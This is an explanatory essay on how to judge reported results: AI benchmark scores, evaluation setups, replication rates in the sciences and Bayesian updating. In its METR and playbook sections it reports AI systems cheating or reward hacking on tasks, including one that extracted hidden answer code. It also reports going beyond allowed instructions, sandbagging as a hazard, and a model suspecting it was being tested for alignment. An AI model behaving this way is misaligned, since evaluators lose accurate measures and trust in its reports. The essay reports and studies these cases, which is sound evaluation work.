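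OpenAI had already found the same effect in Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

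They recommend these settings because they match how people use the model in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's models, and now publishes both kinds of score. Both are legitimate but easy to confuse. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

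The harness is only one part of the setup. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, found that the prompts for GPQA Diamond differ between the common testing programs, and that scores for openly available models depend on which company hosts them. Some hosts cut answers short, and one ignored the requested reasoning effort, so three supposedly different settings performed the same.

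Even a perfect copy of the setup can give a different score by chance. The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), shows roughly how much to expect, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the usual margin of two standard errors is about six points either way. Epoch AI saw one model's scores range from 74% to 80% as it varied the prompt and other settings, and found about as much variation when it repeated the test with the same settings.

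The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran a good check of (b) when it repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. OpenAI had reported that the model solved 57.7% of the 731 public tasks. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it scored 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and 50.5% in a plain command-line harness. The margin of error for such a score is almost four points, so chance could explain the three-point gap in Codex. CAIS also got lower scores than OpenAI for two smaller versions of the model, by 3.7 and 0.3 points, which makes a small systematic difference more likely.

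Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain harness, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported, so the plain harness doesn't always lower scores. CAIS's results broadly support the developers' numbers, but they don't show that the 731 tasks are a good test of programming.

### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model try each one six times. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human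 expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

Sol was hard to measure with this method because it often cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then have no attempts left.

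All three estimates come from one set of attempts. METR, which needed OpenAI's approval to publish because of a confidentiality agreement, doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol can get a passing mark by any means, not whether it can do work that would take an engineer 270 hours. Another evaluator using the same tasks would probably see similar cheating and also have to decide how to score it. If that evaluator also reported 11 hours, the result would support METR's count but not its rule for scoring cheating.

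According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate dropped to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Rerunning the evaluation with automatic scoring alone would probably have given about 13 hours again.

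One way to test (c) is to change the setup on purpose, as Ruth would by testing the tablet in liquid that was already yellow. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, moved to different testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. This is some evidence that the horizons don't depend on one choice of tasks or software, though it is limited because the new set was an enlarged version of the old one. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so two of the three figures for Sol are unreliable. The problem seems to be growing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR was finding these capabilities harder to measure.

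### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. The model is given the code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem for unfair tests.

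OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In one, the hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a model that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

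The 59.4% fault rate applies only to problems that o3 found hard, so we can't conclude from it that most of the benchmark is faulty. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models' results were affected by contamination, which means that a model has already seen the test material or can look it up during the test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory. Re-running the benchmark on the same model would not correct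 for the faulty tests or for anything the model had memorised.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict or checked things the task description had left out. Others let incomplete fixes pass, and some descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

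The best score on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%, so the model behind it failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 200 broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken tasks. Bad tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

CAIS re-ran GPT-5.4 on the same 731 tasks and got a score within three points of OpenAI's. About 30% of the tasks were broken, which the similar scores could not have revealed. OpenAI found the faults by reading the tasks and has since withdrawn its recommendation.

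The audits are self-reports by OpenAI, which competes on these benchmarks. But they include evidence of contamination in OpenAI's own models, and anyone can look up the SWE-bench Verified problems they give as examples. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes similar faults in other benchmarks, including one that accepted "$5" as an answer but rejected "$5.00". In another example, correcting a benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

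### Whether the conclusion follows

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It considers Astra a large advance, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people learn to do has neither, so even a hundred re-runs at 99.9% would not settle whether Astra is AGI.

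OpenAI also calls Astra its most aligned model, meaning roughly the one that best does what people intend. OpenAI's evidence includes a test it built to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its instructions allowed. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Even if an outside evaluator confirmed both figures, they would cover only one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of situation.

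METR cautions that a model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do a day of a professional's work. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, like recent hires, while a professional already knows the project. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear measures of success, and METR has found that models do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

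The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He objects mainly to (d). METR could be right about its own tasks even if the forecasts are wrong.

The claim that a model is the best, or "state of the art", often goes beyond the evidence. Suppose model A scores 60% on four tasks and 95% on a fifth, while model B scores 64% on all five. A has the higher average, 67% against 64%, but B wins four of the five tasks and would lead if the fifth were removed. Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked for weaknesses of this kind among the top models on ten public benchmarks, using checks that need only the published scores. He asked whether the leader's advantage was large compared with the variation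 between tasks, whether it won more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if up to a fifth of them were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one check. Oh doesn't think a leader must pass all three, but he wants authors to claim less when it fails one.

Readers can judge (d) more easily if an evaluator says which conclusions its tests are meant to support. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) names two questions: whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. METR adds that it did not assess whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds or whether the model was aligned. A reader who cites the summary as evidence about compliance or alignment is drawing a conclusion that METR did not draw.

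### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026 as advice for outside evaluators. Much of it concerns how to choose a harness. The company distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different setup for each:

| What the evaluator wants to show | Harness it needs |
|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
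| Comparison: one model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
| Safeguards: the protections around a model hold up | A setup that makes the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question |

By this scheme, ARC Prize's Standard harness suits comparisons between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do. Results also depend on the budget. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as a lower bound.

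The playbook also lists five hazards that can make a score misleading:

- **Reward hacking.** This inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.
- **Contamination.** A model that remembers the answers scores better than it should.
- **Refusals.** A model may score badly because it declines to do the tasks, even if it could do them.
- **Broken problems.** These include unfair tests and missing files, as well as hidden answer files that a model can find.
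- **Sandbagging.** A model may deliberately do badly because a high score would conflict with some goal it has.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is hard to rule out. Apollo, an outside evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to think that high scores might cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. This makes its correct answers weaker evidence of how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

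OpenAI is one of the companies whose models these evaluators test, so its advice deserves some caution. It asks them to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, its own product, and a better harness usually raises scores. Higher scores help OpenAI sell a model, but they can also make the model look more dangerous in a safety test, so the recommendation isn't purely self-serving. OpenAI has a clearer interest in warning that safeguard tests with too large a budget could exaggerate a problem. The warning may still be right, since few attackers have unlimited money, but the company being tested shouldn't decide what budget is realistic. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, including whether a model tends to misbehave.

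### What a report has to state

Some reports leave out so much that a reader can't tell what they would be accepting. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who looked up OpenAI's hallucination test in Astra's system card and found that it "doesn't even include the number of test items". Without that number, nobody can work out whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% was more than chance. Before deciding whether to accept a result, a reader needs to know:

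- **The exact model or sample.** For a model, this includes the version, the reasoning setting and any safeguards. One of the scores OpenAI changed after Astra's launch came from a reasoning level of Sol that customers can't buy. For Ruth, it means the brand and batch of the tablet.
- **The setup.** This covers the harness and the scoring, including how the testers treated cheating. For the enzyme test, it includes the threshold for a hit.
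- **The number of attempts.** The reader should know how many times the testers tried each task, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
- **Exclusions.** Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of technical difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems would fall to about 67% if the model failed all of the other 23.
- **Uncertainty.** A horizon of 11.3 hours means much less once the reader knows that the interval runs from 5 to 40.

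## How often reported results hold up when someone checks

A report can state its setup, exclusions and uncertainty in full and still be wrong. In a few fields, researchers have estimated how often this happens by repeating batches of published studies. The share of results that held up is a base rate for comparable reports. In the social sciences and laboratory biology, that share ranges from about a third to just under two-thirds by the usual test of success. Nobody has worked out an equivalent share for AI developers' scores, but two projects have compared them with outsiders' scores for the same models.

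### Five large replication projects

The best-known project is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which repeated 100 studies from articles that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The 270 contributors could choose only from a small pool of articles at a time, which limited their ability to pick results they doubted. They normally repeated the last experiment in an article, and they showed the original researchers their plans before collecting data. If an effect was as large as the original paper reported, a replication had on average a 92% chance of finding it statistically significant (its statistical power). A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time.

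Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. They tested the most central significant result from each study. They used samples on average about five times as large as the originals, to give them a good chance of detecting effects smaller than the published ones.

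Errington, Mathur and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer biology papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers (*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, 2021). Many papers didn't describe their methods or results fully enough for others to repeat the experiments. Errington, Denis and colleagues report that the data needed to calculate the size of an effect were public for only four of the 193 experiments (*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 2021). If badly documented experiments are also less reliable, the project's success rate overstates how often the field's results hold up.

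The two newest projects appeared in 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The replications tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. The researchers began with a random sample of 1,500 papers, but the 164 are not a random sample because each paper needed a team willing and able to replicate it.

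The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, similarly repeated laboratory experiments by researchers in Brazil. It chose three common methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. The laboratories that repeated the experiments received the methods but not the original paper or its results. An independent committee accepted replications of 45 experiments as valid.

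| Project | What the teams repeated | Share that succeeded | Size of the new effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 35 of 97 (36%) | About half the original |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 social science experiments | 13 of 21 (62%) | About half the original |
| Errington and colleagues | 50 cancer biology experiments | 42 of 97 effects (43%) | Median 85% smaller |
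| Tyner and colleagues (SCORE) | 274 claims from 164 papers | 49% of papers, 55% of claims | Median correlation 0.10, down from 0.25 |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 45 biomedical experiments | 20% to 44%, on five criteria | Median 58% smaller |

In the first four rows, success means the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The psychology figure leaves out three studies that originally found no effect. The cancer figure covers only positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers.

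These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the fields, because the projects chose their studies differently and some of the samples are small. Within SCORE, the rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers, and differences that large could easily arise by chance. The difference within psychology looks more substantial. In the Open Science Collaboration's results, 21 of 42 cognitive studies replicated, compared with 14 of 55 in social and personality psychology.

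The rates also apply mainly to reports that something has an effect. When an original cancer experiment found no effect, the replication's result usually matched (in 11 of 15 cases with numerical results). None of the five projects covers the most expensive kinds of research. The Brazilian teams excluded any experiment that would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat, and the charm experiment would not have qualified for any of the projects.

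For Ruth's hay-fever tablet, the cancer and Brazilian figures are the closest comparison, though neither project repeated drug screens like hers. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen had earlier reported even lower success rates, 25% and 11%, when they tried to repeat promising findings in cancer biology and related fields. But as Errington and colleagues point out, the companies published almost nothing about which studies had failed or how they had repeated them, so readers couldn't check those rates.

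### What counts as a successful replication

In *Making sense of replications*, Nosek and Errington (2017) describe replication as repeating a study's method and getting the same results. They then ask what "the same" means, a question with many answers that often conflict.

In the invented reading experiment, 30 students read a text on paper and 30 on a screen, and those who read on paper got 1.1 more quiz answers right on average. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, so the result is barely significant. A second researcher repeats the experiment with 240 students and finds a difference of 0.4, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9.

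The table applies five common criteria to this pair of results. The last column gives the share of SCORE papers that met each one.

| Criterion | Reading experiment | SCORE papers |
|---|---|---|
| The new result is significant and in the same direction | No, its interval includes zero | 49% |
| The original difference falls inside the new interval | No, 1.1 is above 0.9 | 29% |
| The new difference falls inside the original interval | Yes, 0.4 is between 0.1 and 2.1 | 39% |
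| The two results differ by no more than chance in both studies would explain | Yes, anything from about 0 to 2.2 would pass | 51% |
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | Yes, the combined difference is 0.5, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.0 | 75% |

The replication fails by the first two criteria and succeeds by the other three. Someone who wants to know whether paper helps at all might accept the combined result. A school deciding whether to pay for printing needs to know how much paper helps, and the original figure of 1.1 was a poor estimate of that.

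SCORE used 13 criteria for a successful replication, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Some of that spread arises because the criteria could not all be applied to the same papers. The highest rate comes from combining the original study with its replication, which counts the original evidence a second time. That is reasonable if the original result is unbiased, but an exaggerated original result will inflate the combined one.

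van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested how well such criteria perform with samples of the sizes found in SCORE. They concluded that none could reliably tell whether a result had replicated, because one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information. About 95% of SCORE's claims had only one replication. They therefore combined the two studies to estimate the size of each effect instead, and some of their methods corrected for bias in the original. On the SCORE data, these estimates came out much closer to the replication than to the original paper. A reader who has both numbers should usually give more weight to the second.

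### Why effects shrink and replications fail

In all five projects the new effects were much smaller than the published ones. One cause is selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others depending on how they came out. In the reading experiment, a difference has to be about 1.0 to reach significance with 60 students. Suppose the true difference is 0.5 and many researchers run the experiment, but only those who find a significant result in favour of paper publish it. Every published estimate will then be at least twice the true value, even though nobody has made up any data. The SCORE team examined all 3,066 outcomes reported in 200 papers and found that 2,747 (89.6%) were significant.

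Replications can also fail because the original study exaggerated a real effect. A replication with a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the published size has only about a 39% chance of detecting one half as large. The Open Science Collaboration's 36% success rate alone therefore can't show whether many of the original findings were false or many were real but about half as large as reported.

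Camerer and colleagues used a statistical model to try to separate false findings from real but exaggerated ones. They estimated that 67% of the findings they tested were true, and that the true effects were on average 71% as large as the original papers had reported. If these estimates are right, both false findings and exaggerated effects contributed to the failed replications. In cancer biology, the failed replications looked more like what one would expect if there were no effects at all, though the team's test could not rule out some small real ones.

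Even a perfectly designed replication can miss a real effect by chance. It may also differ from the original study in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and either choice might change the result.

The people repeating a study can also make mistakes. The Brazilian laboratories completed 143 replications, and the committee rejected 53 of them without seeing the results. Departures from the registered plans were very common, often because of problems with equipment or supplies. Without the committee's review, some of the rejected replications would have counted as evidence against the original papers.

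These reasons mean that a single failed replication does not show that the original result was wrong, but they do not explain the whole record of failures. If every effect in the psychology project had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. In the cancer project, 87% of the positive effects were expected to replicate, but only 43% did.

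### Results from the same data

Many published results can't be recovered even from the original data. Besides replicating findings with new data, SCORE re-analyzed original data in what it calls reproducibility tests. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Analysts tested 143 papers and got approximately the published result for 74% of them and exactly that result for 54%.

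The rates were higher when researchers had shared both their data and their computer code: 91% for approximate matches and 77% for exact ones. When analysts had to rebuild the data from public sources such as a census, the rates fell to 38% and 11%. Some of those failures may reflect errors in the rebuilding, but a reader still has a better chance of recovering the reported number if the data and code are available to download.

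SCORE then tested whether the conclusions depended on the choice of analysis. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently answered the original question with the original data, choosing their own methods. Their conclusions matched the paper's in 74% of the analyses. In 24% they found no effect or nothing conclusive, and in 2% they found the opposite effect. But only 34% of the analyses produced an effect size very close to the published one.

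In SCORE, the measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one of these checks may still fail another. For example, an exact match in a re-analysis is limited evidence that new data would give the same result.

Readers can still form a useful opinion before anyone repeats a study. Two groups of people in SCORE predicted which claims would replicate and were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, while three automated systems did not predict consistently well. In psychology, the strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the experience and expertise of the original team did.

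### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Re-running an AI model on a benchmark resembles a replication, though it usually reuses the same questions. Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, using the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error |
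|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by its own standard error. The largest ratio in either direction was 1.0, below the 1.96 needed for significance. Epoch AI concluded that most reported scores agree closely with its own and that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also checked whether developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, and found no sign of it.

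The scores agree closely, but the test could not have detected moderate exaggeration. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. A gap of 5 points would have been significant only for GPT-5 and Grok 4. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap would have had to be about 5.6 points for Grok 4 and 9 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Both sides used the same 198 questions, so comparing their answers question by question might have revealed smaller gaps, but developers seldom publish those answers.

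Only seven of the eight scores were self-reported. Mistral had published no GPQA result for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that self-reported scores tend to be slightly higher.

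Averaging the seven reported scores is more informative than testing each one separately. On average they exceed Epoch's scores by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 3.1 if the errors are independent. The developers may therefore have reported honest averages or added a point or two, but an average excess of 5 points on this benchmark looks unlikely.

That is reassuring about a narrow class of scores. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice and simple to run, and outsiders were bound to test these models because they were their developers' leading ones. A developer has less room to influence such a score, and is more likely to be caught doing so, than with a complicated test of a minor model.

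### Donahue's 194 matched pairs

Donahue's project covers far more ground and finds a larger gap. Across the 194 matched pairs, developers' scores averaged 5.0 percentage points higher than outside scores, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. The project, which was mainly about competition between the United States and China, also compared Chinese and American developers and found no significant difference in how much they exaggerate. The two groups may still differ in accuracy, but this result gives no reason to be more suspicious of Chinese scores.

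The work has serious limits. It is one fellow's project and has not been peer reviewed. Its own audit found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of variants and an arbitrary rule for setting aside extreme gaps. The home page gives a *p*-value of 0.29 for the comparison between countries, while Donahue's description of the project gives 0.13. Neither is close to significant, but the same test on the same data could not produce both. The methods page also calls MiMo-V2-Flash's 0.2-point gap "typical" of the average, which is 25 times as large.

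A gap of 5 points doesn't mean that developers inflated their scores by 5 points. They often run a test with a harness that suits their model, and Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. The outside score can also be wrong. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reproduces a chart from Epoch AI's research in which the open model GLM-4.6 scores around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. An evaluator who used one of the low-scoring hosts could wrongly conclude that an honest developer had inflated its score. SPAR's checks may not have caught every difference of this kind.

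Epoch AI's average gap of a point and Donahue's of 5 points could both be right. Epoch AI looked at leading models on GPQA Diamond, a simple test that leaves few choices about setup. Donahue's pairs come from 15 benchmarks, and the setup matters much more on some kinds of test than on others.

Neither project can detect selective reporting, because both start with the scores that developers chose to publish. A developer that ran 20 benchmarks and published only its 10 best results could pass both comparisons.

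Even so, the 5-point average is a reason for caution when comparing numbers from different sources. If one developer reports 82% for its model and an outside evaluator measures a rival at 79%, the order could easily reverse if the same party tested both. A 3-point lead means more when the same outsider has tested both models in the same way, though it may still be within the margin of error.

### Four AI results that failed a check

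Some AI results have held up much worse. The four below are well known because they failed, so they don't show how common such failures are. They are more useful for seeing what a careful reader might have noticed before anyone re-ran the test.

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the small company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. He had built it on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and published scores that rivalled those of the leading commercial models. Artificial Analysis tested the files he released and found that the model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, though not as well as he had claimed, and users found signs that the server was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training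 data, denied this and later reported that a bug in his test code had inflated two of the mathematics scores.

Shumer's claimed score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was itself a reason for doubt. Researchers already suspected that more than 1% of the official answers were wrong, in which case a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored below 99%. Readers could also have asked how a small company had overtaken much larger laboratories by adjusting a model that anyone could download. Testers using the private server had no way to confirm which model was answering them.

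When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which no earlier model had passed 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, measured about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and the two had also used different sets of problems. The December score may well have been accurate, but OpenAI tuned the released model for everyday use, so customers never received the version that achieved it.

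A reader in December could have noticed that the model was not yet available and that the 25% came from a setting with a very large computing budget. OpenAI's own chart also showed a lower figure, close to the one Epoch AI later found. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had also secretly funded the development of the test, FrontierMath, which was another reason for caution but a harder one to see.

Llama 4 Maverick's reported ranking came from a different version of the model than the one people could download. In April 2025 Meta announced that Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Outsiders soon noticed that the ranked model was an experimental version, which tended to give long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the downloadable version,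 which ranked about 32nd.

Meta's announcement described the Maverick entry as an experimental chat version, and Meta said in small print under a chart that it had optimised the entry for conversation. A reader who compared that description with the name of the downloadable model would have noticed the difference. Epoch's comparison would not have revealed it, since Maverick was one of the eight models included and Meta's reported score passed.

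The most recent case is IQuest-Coder, a Chinese programming model with 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which beat much larger competitors on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, a developer known as Xeophon discovered that the test environment had apparently been set up wrongly. It contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the bug was reported, so the model could look up the official fix and copy it. Most of the score held up when IQuest's team repeated the test in a corrected environment, falling from about 81% to 76%.

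As with Reflection 70B, the warning sign was that a small model had outscored much larger ones. Better training methods can produce such a result, but it is worth an hour of checking. If the developer has published logs of the test, a reader can search them for commands that display a project's later history.

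## How far a report should change one's belief

While a base rate covers a whole class of reports, Bayes' rule gives how far a single report should change one's belief. It combines how likely the claim was before the report with how much more often people report such a claim when it is true than when it is false.

The rule is simplest to state in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25, and an even chance to odds of 1.

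*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving this report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. In Ruth's screen, the odds that any one drug blocked the enzyme were 20 to 980, or about 0.02, and the likelihood ratio of a hit was 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.37, or a 27% chance, which matches the result from counting the hits. The postdoc's report was strong evidence, but the claim was so unlikely at the start that it is still probably false.

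The tablet's place on the list is evidence that it works only if a drug that doesn't work would have been less likely to be listed. If the test had flagged every drug, the tablet would have been on the list either way, and the report should not change Ruth's belief. She could easily miss this by looking only at the top half of the ratio, which is the chance that the tablet would be listed if it worked.

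### How a false claim comes to be reported

The denominator of the ratio has three parts. The first is honest error, where a careful team gets a positive result by chance or from a faulty instrument. The second is selective reporting, where a team tries several analyses and publishes the one that worked. The third is misreporting, where somebody invented the published number or copied it wrongly.

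Suppose a team would report a claim 80% of the time if it were true. If the claim is false, the team has a 5% chance of reporting it through honest error, 9% through selective reporting and 1% through misreporting. These total 15%, so the likelihood ratio is 80/15, or about 5. Considering only honest error would give a ratio of 80/5, or 16.

Misreporting matters most when a result looks overwhelming. Suppose chance would produce a result only once in a million tries, but a reader thinks that if the claim were false, a software bug or fraud would still have a 1% chance of producing the same report. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, however impressive the statistics are. Similarly, a bug in the test code was much more likely than an honest test to produce Matt Shumer's 99.2% score on GSM8K.

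### Ioannidis's formula

The best-known use of this reasoning is by Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He considers a field in which researchers test many possible relationships and report those that reach statistical significance. *R* is the ratio of true relationships to false ones among those they test, *α* is the false-positive rate, and *β* is the chance of missing a true relationship, so the power is 1 − *β*. The share of positive findings that are true is then

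(1 − *β*)*R* / [(1 − *β*)*R* + *α*]

With *R* = 0.25, power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, this comes to 0.2/0.25, or 80%. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, a short letter in reply, pointed out that the formula is Bayes' rule. *R* is the prior odds, and the likelihood ratio of an unbiased study is its power divided by its false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 16, so a positive result raises the odds from 0.25 to 4.

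Ioannidis then adds bias. He defines *u* as the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings because of selective reporting or other faults in design, analysis or presentation. The table follows 1,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true, first without bias and then with it.

| | Positive reports of true hypotheses | Positive reports of false hypotheses | Share of positive reports that are true |
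|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| *u* = 20% | 168 | 192 | 47% |

Without bias, 760 of the 800 false hypotheses give negative results. When researchers turn 20% of those negative results into positives, they add 152 false findings to the 40 that arose by chance. Doing the same with the 40 missed true relationships adds only 8 true findings. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 16 to 3.5.

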